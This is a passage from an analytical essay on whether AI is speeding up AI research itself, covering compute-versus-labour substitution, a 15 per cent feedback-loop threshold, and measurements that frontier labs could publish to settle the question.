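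The growth in research compute is inferred from the company's incentives, not measured. The argument also assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, although a company may have to take chips from training or paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share would reach 80 per cent if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. In that case, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would justify only about 1.5 times as much research compute. However, one researcher METR interviewed said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks, which supports the view that the company had good reason to buy more.

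Whether Tadepalli contradicts METR depends partly on what counts as AI causing an acceleration. If Anthropic added compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, neither gain would have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's split is more relevant to how fast research would have gone with AI but no extra compute. The same question matters for self-sustaining acceleration, in which compute and human labour stay fixed.

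### Why a doubled pace does not settle the question

More staff and chips can double the pace of research without any help from AI. In the model above, a company that increases its staff by half and triples its research compute speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.5^0.55 × 3^0.45, or about 2.05. The speedup would be smaller in practice, because some of this growth would go towards offsetting the greater difficulty of finding new ideas. Leading companies have had plenty of money to grow this much. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

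AI can also cause a large speed-up that does not compound. Suppose a new model doubles research effort once, and later models add nothing. Algorithmic efficiency at first improves twice as fast, but the easy ideas run out sooner, so the pace gradually falls back towards its old level. If the return to research is 2, efficiency approaches four times what it would otherwise have been. During the first few months, this would look the same as the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

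METR's main estimate compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it. To tell a one-time increase from compounding acceleration, researchers would need to know whether the second rate is still rising. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The published figures are compatible with that forecast, but also with a pace that has doubled and will stay at that level.

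### The 15 per cent threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the feedback loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. They calculated that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 per cent per point. They also found ample evidence that this gain has been increasing, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

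An example with round numbers shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds five points to the index, and that the return to research is 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop can then sustain itself if those five points at least double research productivity. Each point must therefore raise productivity by about 15 per cent, because 1.15^5 is about 2. At 9 per cent per point, five points raise productivity only 1.54-fold, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

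The result depends heavily on every input. If the return to research in the example were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. The threshold also depends on how many points a gain in efficiency adds, which is uncertain because better algorithms seem to help large training runs more than small ones.

The 9 per cent figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it has the same weaknesses as the surveys. If engineers report a fourfold gain when the true gain is twofold, the figure falls to about 4.4 per cent per point. Engineering is also only part of research, and faster engineers may have to wait for experiments. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, so if the gain per point has been rising, the latest models contribute more than 9 per cent per point. Recent reports of twelvefold gains suggest that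 it has been rising, but they too are informal estimates by staff.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge vast uncertainty in both their data and their model. The calculation is still useful because it shows that AI can provide a large benefit even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. METR's finding of a doubled pace therefore does not contradict their calculation.

### Whether labour can replace compute

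A company with a fixed supply of chips could keep accelerating only if more or better AI researchers could make up for the lack of extra compute. Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company increases its use of labour relative to compute when labour becomes one per cent cheaper relative to compute.

Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of 1. Keeping his weights of 55 and 45 per cent but changing the elasticity gives very different results when research labour increases tenfold and compute stays fixed:

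| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| 0, so labour cannot replace compute | None |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times |
| 1, as in Greenblatt's model | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times |

Even unlimited labour would speed up progress only about 2.2 times if the elasticity is 0.5, but there is no such ceiling if it is 1 or more.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. Their answer depended on how they treated the size of experiments. Companies could readily replace compute with labour in one version, but hardly at all in the version that allowed for experiments having to grow along with the leading models. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

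Historical data may never show whether a shortage of compute would stop the feedback loop, because AI companies have usually expanded staff and compute together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore argues for testing this directly. METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight does not settle the question either, since a company that can keep buying chips may never run into one.

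### Measurements that would settle it

Anthropic has begun to publish some relevant figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Cunningham and colleagues have a similar list of requests. The most useful measurements would be:

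- **Growth in algorithmic efficiency inside each company.** Companies could report how much less compute they need each year to reach a fixed level of capability. This would separate better algorithms from larger training runs.
- **Spending on each research input.** Yearly figures for staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers would show whether research compute grew as much as Tadepalli supposes.
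- **AI's share of technical advances.** A company could record who proposed, tested and completed each improvement that made its next model better. Counts of tasks or lines of code do not show which work mattered.
- **The gain from one model to the next.** Companies could randomly assign research teams either the newest model or the one before it. The strength of the loop depends on this difference, and nobody would have to work without AI.
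- **The effect of compute on research.** Randomly giving some teams more compute for experiments, and others more AI labour, would show how well one can replace the other.
- **The pace over several generations of models.** After subtracting the effect of extra people and chips, researchers could see whether the pace rises with each new model or levels off after a single step.
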